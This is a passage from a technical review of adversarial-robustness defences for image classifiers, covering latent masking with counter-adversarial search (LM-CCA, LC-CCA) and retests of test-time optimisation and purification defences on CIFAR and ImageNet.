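On real data this control would be incomplete, because when the network classifies a clean image correctly, its prediction is the true label and the mask stays the same. The control changes the mask only for misclassified images, about 15% of the CIFAR-10 test set and 41% of CIFAR-100 for the plain networks. A leak could raise clean accuracy only on those images, so the comparison would still be useful. But *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports label leaking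 even from single-step attacks that didn't receive the true labels. A cleaner option would be random noise within the budget, or a perturbation that changes the network's whole set of predicted probabilities as much as possible without reference to any one class.

If clean accuracy fell back to the level of plain adversarial training, the label had probably been leaking. A fall in robust accuracy would be ambiguous, because the mask would no longer remove the largest changes made by the actual attack, and the limit on the margin would no longer apply in the same form.

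A quick first check for a leak would be to train a classifier on only the 512 zeros and ones of the mask, as Rong and colleagues did with pixels. Accuracy near 10% on CIFAR-10 would make a leak unlikely. High accuracy would suggest a leak but not prove it, because a mask chosen without the label can also depend on what the image shows.

Even a network that passed all of these tests wouldn't be a defence, because the method needs the clean image. A defender who had that image could give it to the plain network and get 84.68% accuracy whatever the attacker did, which is more than latent masking achieves with $k=50$ and no label smoothing. The oracle results show that a ResNet-18 can learn to classify most attacked images from 462 of its activations, chosen using the clean image. To be useful in practice, the network would have to find a similar subset from the attacked image alone.

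## Selecting consistent features without the clean image

A deployed network has no clean original to compare with the image it receives. Ozfatura and colleagues therefore replace the oracle with a search that starts from the received image and looks for a nearby image with smaller penultimate-layer activations, to use as the reference. They call the search a compressive counter-adversarial attack (CCA) because it changes pixels by gradient steps, as an attack does, but shrinks the activations instead of raising the loss. With CCA, a ResNet-18 reached 63.4% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD-20, compared with 47.33% for plain adversarial training. Nobody seems to have tested whether the gain holds against an attacker who takes the search into account.

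### The counter-adversarial step

Let $x'$ be the received image, attacked or not, and $z(x')$ its 512 penultimate activations. CCA starts at $\hat{x}_0=x'$ and repeats the update

$$\hat{x}_{t+1}=\Pi_{B(x',\epsilon)}\!\left(\hat{x}_t-\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\lVert z(\hat{x}_t)\rVert_1\big)\right).$$

The $\ell_1$ norm is the sum of absolute values, which here equals the sum of the activations because none of them can be negative. CCA takes ten steps of 2/255 and stays within 8/255 of the received image, the same limit as the attacker's. It doesn't need a label or class prediction, so an attacker can't mislead it by causing a wrong prediction, which is how CAS was misled. CCA makes classification slower, because each image needs eleven forward and ten backward passes instead of one forward pass.

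Ozfatura and colleagues use the resulting reference image $\hat{x}$ in two ways. Latent masking with CCA (LM-CCA) classifies the received image, but first removes the $k$ activations with the largest differences

$$|z_i(\hat{x})-z_i(x')|.$$

During training, LM-CCA still uses the clean image as its reference, so the network is trained with the oracle's mask and the substitute is used only at test time. Latent compression with CCA (LC-CCA) has no mask and classifies the reference image itself. It doesn't fix the number of suppressed activations in advance, which is useful if some images have more inconsistent features than others.

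Ozfatura and colleagues shrink the activations because attacks add false ones. Suppose that 462 of the 512 activations are consistent, but nobody knows which. If some image near $x'$ had exactly 462 non-zero activations, they argue, the network could use that image instead of a mask. The number of non-zero activations gives no useful gradient, so they reduce the sum of the activations instead. They concede that such an image may not exist. Even if it did, its 462 non-zero activations might not be the consistent ones.

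The evidence for false activations is also weakest for the adversarially trained networks that CCA runs on, because adversarial training reduced the increase that Bai and colleagues had measured.

Nor does the sum distinguish false activations from true ones. The attacked picture of a cat in the five-channel example has activations of 1.6, 1.2, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.7, which add up to 5.1. The first two channels support "cat" and the last two strongly support "dog". CCA could reduce the sum to 3.5 in either of these ways:

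| Activations of the reference image | Removed by LM-CCA with $k=2$ | Margin of cat, LM-CCA | Margin of cat, LC-CCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5, 1.1, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 | 4 and 5 | 1.74 | 1.16 |
| 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.8, 0.5 | 1 and 2 | −2.13 | −0.66 |

Both variants restore the label "cat" in the first case and output "dog" in the second. The two reference images score equally well in the search. The one it finds depends on which activations are easiest to lower by changing the pixels, and CCA works only if the attack raised most of those activations.

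### Results on CIFAR-10

The training settings and the baseline are the same as for the oracle, so the figures to beat are 47.33% robust and 84.68% clean accuracy. These are the results at the last epoch for four values of the label-smoothing parameter γ:

| γ | LM-CCA robust (%) | LM-CCA clean (%) | LC-CCA robust (%) | LC-CCA clean (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 55.64 | 79.47 | 55.8 | 80.21 |
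| 0.1 | 63.4 | 82.15 | 56.86 | 79.12 |
| 0.15 | 62.21 | 81.75 | 55.53 | 79.68 |
| 0.2 | 55.1 | 79.49 | 54.63 | 82 |

Ozfatura and colleagues chose γ = 0.1 for LM-CCA and γ = 0.2 for LC-CCA as their main results. LM-CCA is more sensitive to this choice, as its robust accuracy varies by 8.3 points with γ, compared with 2.2 points for LC-CCA. At γ = 0.05 and 0.2, the two methods have about the same robust accuracy, so masking has a clear advantage over compression at only two of the four values. LM-CCA also trained less smoothly. At γ = 0.2, its best epoch had 64.58% robust accuracy, 9.5 points more than its last, but only 74.57% clean accuracy.

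*Less is More* gives two sets of figures for LC-CCA at γ = 0.05. One table has the figures above, and another has 55.64% and 79.47%, the same as the LM-CCA figures for that γ. The difference is probably a copying error and is less than one percentage point.

The comparison doesn't include a plain network with label smoothing, so some of the gain could come from the smoothing. Smoothing is unlikely to explain all of it, because one version of LC-CCA without smoothing still reached 54.49% robust and 85.97% clean accuracy. Robust overfitting doesn't explain the gain either, because LM-CCA's lead at γ = 0.1 grows slightly, from 16.1 to 17.8 points, when the two networks are compared at their best epochs.

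Ozfatura and colleagues also compare LM-CCA with the 51.23% that Yan and colleagues reported for CIFS, but the two defences were not tested under equal conditions. The CIFS figure is the lowest from a series of attacks that put different weights on the defence's own probes. There was no similar search for LM-CCA's weakest point.

Without the clean image, robust accuracy is about 18 points lower than the oracle's 81.63%, which was measured with 50 activations removed and no label smoothing. At γ = 0.1, the value used for LM-CCA, the oracle reached 89.02%, so the difference is nearly 26 points. *Less is More* doesn't give $k$ for LM-CCA, but if it was also 50, the two results at γ = 0.1 come from the same training procedure and differ only in the reference image used at test time. The oracle almost closed the gap between clean and robust accuracy, but with LM-CCA the gap is 18.8 points.

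### A smaller gain on CIFAR-100

On CIFAR-100 with γ = 0.1, LM-CCA raised robust accuracy by 4.72 points at the last epoch, from 23.87% to 28.59%, and lowered clean accuracy by about one point. At the best epochs, it raised robust accuracy by 2.35 points, from 28.61% to 30.96%. Stopping plain adversarial training at its best epoch gives almost the same robust accuracy as training LM-CCA to the end and needs no extra computation at test time, but clean accuracy is about two points lower.

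LC-CCA shows the same pattern. At γ = 0.2 it gained 5.43 points at the last epoch and 2.5 at the best epoch. LM-CCA reached the highest robust accuracy on CIFAR-100, 33.91%, at its best epoch with γ = 0.15, but its clean accuracy was then 6.4 points below the plain network's.

The oracle raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 to 46.38% with $k=50$ and γ = 0.1, a gain of 22.5 points at the last epoch. LM-CCA achieves about a fifth of that gain, compared with almost two fifths on CIFAR-10. Ozfatura and colleagues don't explain the difference. One possibility is that with 100 classes, more channels are shared between classes, so a general reduction of the activations removes more of what the network needs.

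### A reference image up to twice the budget away

The attacked image may differ from the clean one by up to ε per pixel value, and the reference image may differ from the attacked one by up to another ε. Ozfatura and colleagues acknowledge that the reference can therefore lie up to 2ε from the clean image, and that CCA may damage useful features along with the false ones. For example, if an attacker raises a clean pixel value from 0.500 to 0.531, CCA might lower it back to 0.500, but it might also raise it to 0.563, which is beyond the attacker's limit.

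To measure how much it matters that the reference image can leave the ε-ball around the clean image, they used an oracle to project it back. Without label smoothing, LC-CCA then reached 82% robust accuracy and 85.11% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. At γ = 0.1, robust accuracy was 79.3% and clean accuracy was 90.48%, compared with 56.86% and 79.12% without the projection. They conclude that leaving the ball is LC-CCA's main limitation.

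Besides limiting the distance, the oracle's projection gives CCA information about which way to move individual pixels to undo the attack. PGD pushes many pixels to the edge of the ball. If a pixel sits at its clean value plus ε, the projection cancels every step that would raise it further, so CCA can only move it towards its clean value and perhaps past it. Some of the gain of more than 20 points probably comes from this information, and a better search without the clean image couldn't recover it.

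In training, the clean image is always available. Ozfatura and colleagues therefore also trained networks with the projection around the clean image and tested them with ordinary CCA. In some runs they enlarged the training ball by a small margin. At γ = 0.05, the results were as follows:

| Furthest distance of the reference from the clean image in training | Robust (%) | Clean (%) |
|---|---|---|
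| 8/255 | 55.43 | 89.85 |
| 9/255 | 59.87 | 88.78 |
| 10/255 | 59.15 | 88.51 |
| 16/255 (ordinary LC-CCA) | 55.8 | 80.21 |

The second row shows the best result for a version of LC-CCA that needs no oracle at test time. Its robust accuracy is 12.5 points higher than that of plain adversarial training, and its clean accuracy is 4.1 points higher. With more label smoothing (γ = 0.1) and the same distance, robust accuracy fell to 55.02% while clean accuracy rose to 90.01%.

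Both accuracies increase, but the high clean accuracy could be a sign that the networks themselves are less robust. They train on reference images that CCA has moved partly back towards the clean ones. These images are milder than the examples in ordinary adversarial training, and milder examples usually give a network higher clean accuracy and less robustness of its own. If that happened here, the robust accuracy depends heavily on the ten steps at test time, and an attacker who can neutralise those steps would face a network weaker than the plain one. Testing these networks with CCA switched off would show whether this is the case, but *Less is More* doesn't include that test.

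### Four images before and after CCA

For four test images, Ozfatura and colleagues used cosine similarity to measure how closely the penultimate activations matched those of the clean image. Cosine similarity is 1 if two sets of activations have the same proportions.

| Clean image | Label under attack | Similarity, attacked image | Similarity, after CCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frog | bird | 0.84 | 0.93 |
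| Cat | frog | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Deer | airplane | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Cat | bird | 0.91 | 0.94 |

CCA moved the activations closer to the clean ones in all four cases, although in two of them the images didn't look any cleaner. Ozfatura and colleagues infer that CCA corrects the activations without necessarily repairing the image.

They chose these images because the network misclassified them under attack and classified them correctly after CCA, so we would expect similarity to rise. The similarity on images where CCA fails and the effect on clean images would be more informative, since a defender has to run CCA on clean images too. Small differences in similarity can also matter a lot. The network misclassified the second cat at a similarity of 0.91 but classified the frog correctly at 0.93.

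### How the search hides the gradient

*Less is More* doesn't state whether PGD's gradients passed through the ten inner steps. If they didn't, PGD attacked the network without CCA, and CCA then corrected images that PGD hadn't optimised to withstand it. Robust accuracy measured this way can be far too high.

Passing the gradients through the steps would help less than one might expect. Each step moves a pixel by exactly 2/255 up or down, or not at all, so the reference image has the form

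$$\hat{x}=x'+c(x'),$$

where every entry of $c$ is a multiple of 2/255 between −8/255 and 8/255, apart from pixels near the limits of the brightness range. A tiny change in $x'$ usually leaves $c$ as it was. The derivative of $c$ is therefore zero almost everywhere, and for LC-CCA the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_{x'}L(f(\hat{x}),y)=\nabla_{\hat{x}}L(f(\hat{x}),y).$$

This is the same gradient that BPDA would produce by treating the whole search as the identity function. The attacker can use it to make the current reference image worse if CCA keeps making the same correction, but not to make CCA correct the image differently. LM-CCA adds a second hard choice, the selection of the $k$ largest differences, and the gradient doesn't reflect changes in that selection either.

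An example with a single pixel shows the consequence. Let $t$ be the attacker's shift in units of the budget, so it ranges from −1 to 1. Suppose the sum of activations peaks at $t=0.3$. CCA then moves the pixel by a full budget, down if $t$ is below 0.3 and up if it is above. Let the network's margin for the true class at position $u$ be $1-0.4(u+0.6)^2$.

| Attacker's shift | Reference position | Margin |
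|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0.94 |
| −1 | −2 | 0.22 |
| 0.4 | 1.4 | −0.60 |

The margin falls as $t$ decreases from 0, so PGD starting at 0 moves to −1, where the margin is still positive, and stays there. A shift of 0.4 in the other direction from 0 would have changed the label. PGD-20 and PGD-40 end at the same point and produce the same wrong result.

### Agreement between PGD-20 and PGD-40

To provide further evidence of robustness, Ozfatura and colleagues doubled the number of attack steps. On CIFAR-10 at γ = 0.1, LM-CCA's accuracy fell from 63.4% to 62.87% and LC-CCA's from 56.86% to 56.72%. On CIFAR-100, accuracy changed by at most 0.06 points for the four networks they tested. This rules out the possibility that the original attack simply stopped too early, but not that it was moving in the wrong direction.

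Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020) provide a clear counterexample in *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*. They trained a WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10 without adversarial examples but with a label-smoothing factor of 0.9, so the training target was 0.19 for the correct class and 0.09 for each of the others. They attacked this network and an adversarially trained one with PGD, APGD on cross-entropy, and ODI, which restarts PGD 20 times from points chosen to make the network's outputs as varied as possible.

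| Network | PGD-20 (%) | PGD-40 (%) | APGD-CE (%) | ODI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 51.24 | 51.14 | 49.35 | 49.13 |
| Label smoothing only | 74.83 | 73.15 | 6.86 | 0.15 |

Doubling the steps lowered the second network's accuracy by less than two points, although almost none of that accuracy was real. Replacing cross-entropy with the margin loss in PGD still left accuracy at 74.10%. The attack needed better starting points or larger steps. Even without a stronger attack, the rise in accuracy from 64.01% under PGD-10 to 74.83% under PGD-20 was a warning sign.

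LM-CCA also uses label smoothing, but if its gradients are masked, smoothing is probably not the cause. The inner search and the hard mask are likelier causes. Fu and colleagues saw a marked effect on PGD only at smoothing factors above 0.3, and LM-CCA's main result uses 0.1. In *Guidance Through Surrogate*, Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2022) found that label smoothing raised a ResNet-18's accuracy under PGD-20 from 0% to about 75% when they trained it on single-step examples, but that the masking was much weaker when they trained on ten-step examples, as LM-CCA does.

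### What a sufficient evaluation would include

The published tests of LM-CCA and LC-CCA use only PGD-20 and PGD-40. They do not include AutoAttack, transfer attacks, query attacks or an attack designed for CCA. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) gives recommendations for defences of this kind, most of which apply directly.

The easiest test to run is a transfer attack, using perturbations made on the same network without CCA and on other robust networks. The attacker should transfer the highest-loss perturbation for every image, including those where the attack failed. AutoAttack's standard software returns the unchanged image after a failure, so transferring its output would mostly test a robust network on clean images. The accuracy of the network without CCA has to appear next to the result, because otherwise readers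 can't tell what the search adds.

Black-box attacks such as Square come next and would avoid the problem in the one-pixel example. RayS, another attack that Croce and colleagues recommend, needs only the predicted label. If CCA makes the network more robust, the network should also do better under these attacks with CCA than without it.

White-box attacks should target the complete defence, with several losses and many restarts. If the exact gradient is uninformative, the tester can try different approximations. Against one defence that also changes the image before classifying it, Croce and colleagues averaged the gradients at all the intermediate images instead of only the last one, to push the whole search path towards a wrong label. Estimating the gradient from points further apart, as Tramèr and colleagues proposed against k-winners-take-all, would suit LM-CCA's mask.

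Finally, an attack should aim at the assumption behind the defence. CCA assumes that an adversarial image has excess activations to remove. An attacker could look for an image that the network misclassifies and whose activations are already small, for example by increasing

$$L(f(x'),y)-\lambda\lVert z(x')\rVert_1,$$

where λ sets how much the second aim counts. Another option is to maximise the average loss over random points within ε of $x'$, so that CCA finds mostly misclassified images wherever it moves. Neither attack has to differentiate through the search.

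Later work on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, has included tests of this type. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) describes a defence that also moves the received image by gradient steps at test time. Its main experiments assume an attacker who doesn't know about these steps, but it also derives an attack whose loss includes the defence's step. *ATAC* (2025) tests both that defence and its own against attacks designed for each. Copying the first paper's attack for a ResNet-18 with CCA would achieve little, because the sum of ReLU activations is piecewise linear in the pixels. Its gradient is constant within each linear region, so differentiating it again, as the attack requires, gives zero almost everywhere.

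No published work appears to retest LM-CCA or LC-CCA or develop them further. Meymani and Razavi-Far (2026), in *On the Impact of Feature Reduction Techniques on Adversarial Attacks*, describe the gains under PGD as substantial but don't test them. They also describe the mask as a comparison of activations before and after an attack, which is how the oracle version works. Croce and colleagues retested nine defences that run an optimisation or another iterative procedure at test time and listed fourteen more, but included neither LM-CCA nor LC-CCA. The 63.4% from PGD-20 is therefore still only an upper bound, and PGD-40 has already lowered it to 62.87%.

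## Retests of defences that optimise at test time

Many other proposed defences, like CCA, run an optimisation on every image before classifying it. Croce and colleagues retested nine of them in 2022, giving them the kind of testing that CCA has not had. One team chose all the attacks, so the study is best treated as one piece of evidence rather than nine independent ones.

### Changing the image or changing the network

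Croce and colleagues divide the defences into two groups. Input purification changes the image before passing it to an unchanged network. Model adaptation instead changes the network's weights, normalisation statistics or activations. LC-CCA purifies the input. LM-CCA falls in between, since it searches among images but uses the result to mask activations.

Both approaches are based on the reasonable hope that an adaptive defence has an easier task than a static model, meaning the same network without extra computation at test time. The static model has to classify every image in the ε-ball correctly, while the adaptive defence only has to get from an attacked image to some nearby state in which the network is right.

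The same computation also interferes with standard attacks. A long series of steps can mask the gradient, as it may in CCA, and BPDA with the identity function becomes less accurate as the series gets longer. If a defence takes 400 times as long to run as the static model, each step of an attack on it also takes 400 times as long, which tempts testers to use fewer attack steps.

The table shows results on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, or 2/255 for closed-loop control. The neural ODE layer and closed-loop control change the activations, and the other seven defences change the image.

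| Defence | Inference time | Attack in the retest | Reported (%) | Retest (%) | Static model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural ODE layer | 2× | APGD, transferred | 57.76 | 52.2 | 53.9 |
| Closed-loop control | 59× | APGD with BPDA | 34.5 | 5.6 | 0.0 |
| Hedge defence | 46× | APGD with BPDA and EOT, transferred | 65.70 | 61.0 | 63.0 |
| Anti-adversary layer | 8× | RayS | 79.2 | 66.6 | 66.6 |
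| Self-supervised purification | 518× | APGD with BPDA | 51.02 | 3.7 | 0.0 |
| Purification with a class-aware discriminator | 4× | APGD | 65.07 | 12.6 | 7.7 |
| AID-purifier | 40× | APGD with BPDA | 52.65 | 43.8 | 49.3 |
| Contrastive purification | 407× | APGD with BPDA and EOT | 63.83 | 58.4 | 59.4 |
| Score-based purification | 176× | APGD with EOT | 69.71 | 33.7 | 0.0 |

None of the nine significantly improved on static defences. Five of them started from a static model that was already robust. Four of those (the neural ODE layer, hedge defence, AID-purifier and contrastive purification) made the model less robust, and the fifth, the anti-adversary layer, made no difference.

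Some of these losses are small, such as the neural ODE layer's 1.7 points (17 images out of 1,000), and all the accuracy figures are upper bounds. AID-purifier's loss of 5.5 points is more convincing, but on SVHN it raised robust accuracy at 12/255 from 10.5% to 29.1%, or to 25.0% under a longer attack. The static model in that test was unusually weak, and Croce and colleagues say that standard adversarial training can reach more than 40% in the same setting.

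Score-based purification raised robust accuracy the most, from 0.0% to 33.7%. It adds noise to the image, then passes it through a network trained to remove noise. Its developers had attacked it with BPDA, although the whole procedure is differentiable. An attack using the exact gradient, averaged over 200 random runs at each of only ten steps, halved the reported accuracy. The remaining accuracy is well below that of a ResNet-18 with plain adversarial training, and inference takes 176 times as long.

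### A layer that only raises confidence

An attack lowers a network's confidence in the correct label, so Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2021), in *Combating Adversaries with Anti-Adversaries*, proposed raising the confidence again. Their layer takes the network's own prediction $\hat{y}$ for the received image $x'$ and changes the image to make that prediction more certain:

$$\gamma_{k+1}=\gamma_k-\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_\gamma L(f(x'+\gamma_k),\hat{y})\big),\qquad \gamma_0=0.$$

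The defence takes two steps with α = 0.15 and no projection, so a pixel value can move by up to 0.3, almost ten times the attacker's limit. The network then classifies $x'+\gamma$. The whole process needs three forward passes, two backward passes and no retraining.

If the prediction was wrong to begin with, the layer makes the network more certain of the wrong label. Apart from rare numerical accidents, the labels stay the same, and so do the adversarial examples. Only the scores change. Suppose there are two classes and the layer moves the margin by 5 in whichever direction it already points:

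| Margin of the true class before the layer | Probability without the layer | Probability with the layer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.996 |
| 0.1 | 0.525 | 0.994 |
| −0.1 | 0.475 | 0.006 |

When an attacker reduces the margin from 0.5 to 0.1, the probability falls by 0.097 without the layer and by 0.002 with it. The label changes at the same point in both cases. With larger margins, the difference is lost to rounding, as it was for the ballot classifiers. This hampers PGD and also Square, which compares scores.

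Alfarra and colleagues report that the layer raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 60.53% to 79.21% for a network trained with adversarial weight perturbation, a variant of adversarial training that also perturbs the weights. They report a larger gain for an ordinarily trained ResNet-18, from 4.8% to 72.7% under NES, a score-based query attack, although the layer can't have removed any of that network's adversarial examples.

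They also prove that SimBA, another query attack, needs more queries against the layer and never succeeds if the layer's step is at least as large as the attacker's. The theorem covers only SimBA's search method and doesn't imply that no adversarial examples exist.

Alfarra and colleagues concede that any adversarial example for the base network also fools the defended one, which is the decisive objection to their defence. They conclude that the base network's robust accuracy is a lower bound on the defended network's, but their argument implies that it is an upper bound. They defend the layer on the practical grounds that commercial services hide their models' internals and attackers usually have to rely on queries.

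The retest also weakens the case for that defence. The RayS attack uses only the predicted label, which the layer doesn't alter. With 10,000 queries per image, it reduced accuracy to 66.6% both with and without the layer. Alfarra and colleagues had also tried a label-only attack, but it left both networks at 86.0%, close to their clean accuracy of about 88%, so it was probably too weak to test the defence.

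Even 66.6% overstates robustness. When Croce and colleagues made adversarial examples on the static model with APGD and transferred them to both versions, the accuracy of each fell to 63.7%.

### Attacking every class at once

Wu, Pan and colleagues (2021) proposed Hedge defence in *Attacking Adversarial Attacks as A Defense*. They noticed that a little random noise undoes many successful attacks. In their most extreme case, adding noise to images produced by FAB raised an ordinarily trained network's accuracy from 0.04% to 84.37%. The same network scored 0% under PGD with or without noise. FAB's perturbations are so small that its images lie just across the decision boundary, where almost any small change can bring them back.

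Hedge defence replaces the noise with a search. From a random start within 8/255 of the received image, it takes 20 signed steps of 4/255 to increase the cross-entropy summed over all $C$ classes:

$$S=\sum_{c=1}^{C}-\log p_c.$$

Adversarial training should flatten the score of the true class around each image, so a search that attacks every class equally should lower the false class's score more than the true one's. Wu and colleagues checked this on a network trained with TRADES. The true class usually had the flatter score where the defence corrected a label, and the steeper score where it made a correct label wrong.

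The formula casts some doubt on that explanation. The derivative of $S$ with respect to the logit $z_j$ is $Cp_j-1$, so the search favours raising the logit of every class with above-average probability, and that of the most probable class most of all. With two classes, small steps can only strengthen the existing prediction, as the anti-adversary layer does. Wu and colleagues support their method with a two-class analysis, but they analyse lowering the sum of the raw scores instead of raising the sum of the cross-entropies, so this problem does not arise there.

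With ten classes, the true class can still overtake if its logit responds more strongly to the pixels. Something like this may happen in practice, because the search raised the worst-case accuracy of the network used for the 65.70% result, while random noise alone didn't.

That 65.70% counts an image as robust only if the network classifies it correctly under all nine attacks tried. The static model scored 63.22% by the same rule. However, all nine attacks had targeted the static model, and the defence then processed the finished images. Wu and colleagues argue that a defence shouldn't interfere while an attack is being computed, since this makes the attack much worse. But if an attack on the full defence does poorly, the attack may just need improving. Wu and colleagues also tried several attacks that took the defence into account and report that it survived them. According to Croce and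 colleagues, the adaptive attack on the full defence ignored the random start.

Croce and colleagues rebuilt the defence from its description, because no code was available. They ran APGD through it with BPDA and averaged over four random starts. While making the perturbations they used only five of the defence's 20 steps, and then tested the images on the full version. The results for three networks were:

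| Static model (%) | Hedge defence, attack on the static model (%) | Hedge defence, worst of both attacks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 63.0 | 65.9 | 61.0 |
| 59.2 | 65.5 | 59.2 |
| 45.0 | 54.1 | 45.2 |

The apparent gain is visible in the middle column but not in the last. One defended network scored 69.2% on images transferred from AutoAttack's default output, which includes unchanged images, but 65.9% when the highest-loss images were transferred instead. The unchanged images are probably why Wu and colleagues found AutoAttack weaker than plain PGD against their defence.

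Each prediction needs 21 forward and 20 backward passes, almost twice as many as CCA.

### Steering the activations without a reference

Closed-loop control is closer to the idea of consistent features, because it is designed to repair activations directly. In engineering, a controller corrects a system by comparing its actual state with a reference state. Chen, Li and Zhang (2021), in *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Close-loop Control*, point out that a network has no such reference at test time. Ozfatura and colleagues had the same problem when their oracle could no longer use the clean image.

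The substitute here is a model of what activations normally look like. For each layer, the defence learns a lower-dimensional surface near which clean activations lie, using principal component analysis or a small auto-encoder. If $h_i$ is the activation vector at layer $i$ and $P_i$ projects onto the surface, the defence adds a correction $u_i$ chosen by gradient descent to reduce

$$\sum_i \big\lVert (h_i+u_i)-P_i(h_i+u_i)\big\rVert_2^2.$$

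It optimises the corrections for all layers together, since each one changes the activations further on.

Projecting activations onto the surface can remove the part of an attack that pushes them off it, but not movement along it. Su and colleagues found that a targeted attack can give an image of an aeroplane roughly the same penultimate-layer activations as an image of a ship. Ship activations are normal, so a projection would do little to correct them.

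Croce and colleagues got the 34.5% in the table by repeating the developers' original test, which used images made on the static model. They trained their own ResNet-20 and searched for settings that the paper and code didn't specify. The developers had claimed about 50% at a budget of 2/255, and only 11% at 8/255.

An attacker can let the defence compute its corrections, treat them as constants, and take the gradient of the final forward pass. Chen and colleagues had argued that an adaptive attack was infeasible because it would have to steer the corrections towards zero and differentiate through their optimisation, but this attack does neither. With the same 20 steps of PGD, it lowered accuracy from 34.5% to 9.5%, and with APGD to 5.6%. The defence needs only five forward and four backward passes, but took 59 times as long as the static model.

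The static model was trained in the ordinary way and had 0% robust accuracy, so the test doesn't show what closed-loop control would add to an adversarially trained network. *Self-Healing Robust Neural Networks via Closed-Loop Control* (2022) describes a more developed version of the approach, which also pulls activations towards learned surfaces at each layer. The retest covered only the earlier version.

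### Advice to testers and reasons for hope

Most of Croce and colleagues' recommendations already came up in the discussion of CCA. For randomised defences, they advise averaging over runs or fixing the random seed. Fixing the seed lowered contrastive purification's accuracy from 58.4% to 56.4%, so some of its remaining resistance came from chance.

They also expect an adaptive attack to do more damage than a generic one. The papers on AID-purifier and contrastive purification both reported adaptive attacks that did no better than generic ones. Those results should have prompted a search for stronger adaptive attacks.

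The researchers limit their verdict to the nine defences and still call optimising at test time promising. It has helped networks cope with natural corruptions of images. They also suggest that the extra computation could become an advantage if it forced the attacker to use even more, and they ask for any gain to be reported alongside the computation it requires.

### Purification with diffusion models

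Newer defences use stronger models of what images look like. In diffusion purification, a diffusion model removes noise from the received image, ideally including the attacker's perturbation. Nie and colleagues proposed a version of this in 2022. According to *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025), Lee and Kim defeated that version in 2023 and proposed an improved one, but tested theirs only with the attack that had worked on the earlier one.

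Räber and colleagues attacked the improved version on ImageNet at 8/255. They first replaced the defence's gradient with that of a separate network trained to imitate the defence. Accuracy on 100 images was 69% under this attack and 68% without it. The attack failed because the imitation was useless, so the result is not evidence that the defence is robust.

They then shortened the defence to nine diffusion steps so that they could compute the exact gradient, and ran 100 steps of PGD with averaging. Of 64 images that the network had originally classified correctly, it still got 28.1% right on average over the second half of the attack. Including errors on clean images, its overall accuracy was about 20%. This figure is rough because the sample was tiny and the defence was weakened. The attack processed 16 images per day on each A100 graphics card, which explains why larger tests are rare.

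Multi-resolution defences have done no better in retests. In 2024 Fort and Lakshminarayanan claimed that *Ensemble everything everywhere*, which combines information from several image scales and does not optimise at test time, beat the models on RobustBench. Räber and colleagues report that Zhang and colleagues used adaptive attacks in 2025 to show that the model was still very vulnerable.

### Compression and realistic reconstructions

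The main experiments in *Keep It Real* test a kind of purification that needs less computation. The defence compresses and reconstructs the received image before classifying it, in the hope that lossy compression discards the perturbation along with other fine detail.

Compression models can be designed for low distortion or high realism. Low distortion means that each reconstruction is close to its original. High realism means that the reconstructions as a group are statistically hard to tell from natural images, even if their details are invented. For example, a realistic model may replace the exact texture of a tree's leaves with another plausible texture.

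Räber and colleagues tested this with an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet. One compression model, Hyperprior, aims only for low distortion. With it in place, white-box PGD at 4/255 left the classifier's accuracy at 78.84%, slightly above the clean accuracy of 78.73%. When they replaced Hyperprior's gradient with the gradient of a network that imitates it, accuracy dropped to 0.98%, so the first result was almost entirely due to gradient masking.

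CRDR, another compression model, has a setting for realism, which allows a fairer comparison. These are its accuracies on 5,000 images under white-box PGD:

| PGD steps | Low realism, 4/255 (%) | High realism, 4/255 (%) | Low realism, 8/255 (%) | High realism, 8/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean images) | 46.14 | 62.02 | 46.14 | 62.02 |
| 10 | 16.24 | 36.10 | 8.56 | 24.36 |
| 50 | 9.38 | 23.30 | 3.12 | 10.86 |
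| 100 | 8.24 | 20.84 | 2.42 | 8.86 |
| 400 | 7.68 | 19.22 | 1.52 | 6.46 |

Realism helps at every number of steps. Only part of the advantage comes from better clean accuracy. After 400 steps at 4/255, accuracy with high realism is 31% of its clean value, compared with 17% for low realism.

Räber and colleagues conclude that gradient masking does not explain the benefit of realism. Their best evidence is a comparison of how irregular the loss is around attacked images. The loss varied about six times as much with CRDR as with the bare classifier, but slightly less at high realism than at low realism. Both realism settings mask the gradient to some extent, but higher realism doesn't seem to increase the masking.

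However, one of their attacks used gradients computed at a lower realism setting against the high-realism model, and at 8/255 this reduced accuracy from 23.92% to 21.18%. The model's own gradient therefore did not give the strongest attack. Realism probably provides some real robustness, but the amount is uncertain and much smaller than the ten-step results suggest.

The comparison of CRDR with other defences also uses those ten-step results. At 4/255, CRDR scored 35.88%, a little above the 33.20% of an adversarially trained network. Increasing the attack from 10 to 100 steps lowers CRDR's accuracy by about 15 points. Wu and colleagues tested an adversarially trained ResNet-101 on ImageNet at the same budget, and the same increase lowered its accuracy by less than one point, from 34.02% to 33.18%. CRDR would therefore almost certainly score below the adversarially trained network under a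 longer attack.

Compression also does not help networks that are already robust. Räber and colleagues put CRDR in front of the top 11 ImageNet models on RobustBench, and robust accuracy fell for every one. Swin-L with MeanSparse fell from 65.12% to 60.18% at 4/255. They suggest that compression may discard the features these models rely on.

In a last experiment, the defence compressed each image with JPEG 50 times. Accuracy at 8/255 was 67.92% when the attack followed the gradient through all 50 rounds, but 7.10% when it used the gradient of a single round. The attack on the hedge defence took a similar shortcut by running five steps instead of 20.

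### Implications for CCA

These results lower confidence in LM-CCA's 63.4% but don't refute it. In all five cases where the static model was already robust, the gain from test-time optimisation disappeared under a better attack. The anti-adversary layer lost the most, 15.5 points when APGD images from the static model are included. LM-CCA's whole lead over plain adversarial training under PGD-40 is also 15.5 points. Hedge defence is the most similar to LM-CCA, since it also takes signed steps within 8/255 of the received image and doesn't need the true label.

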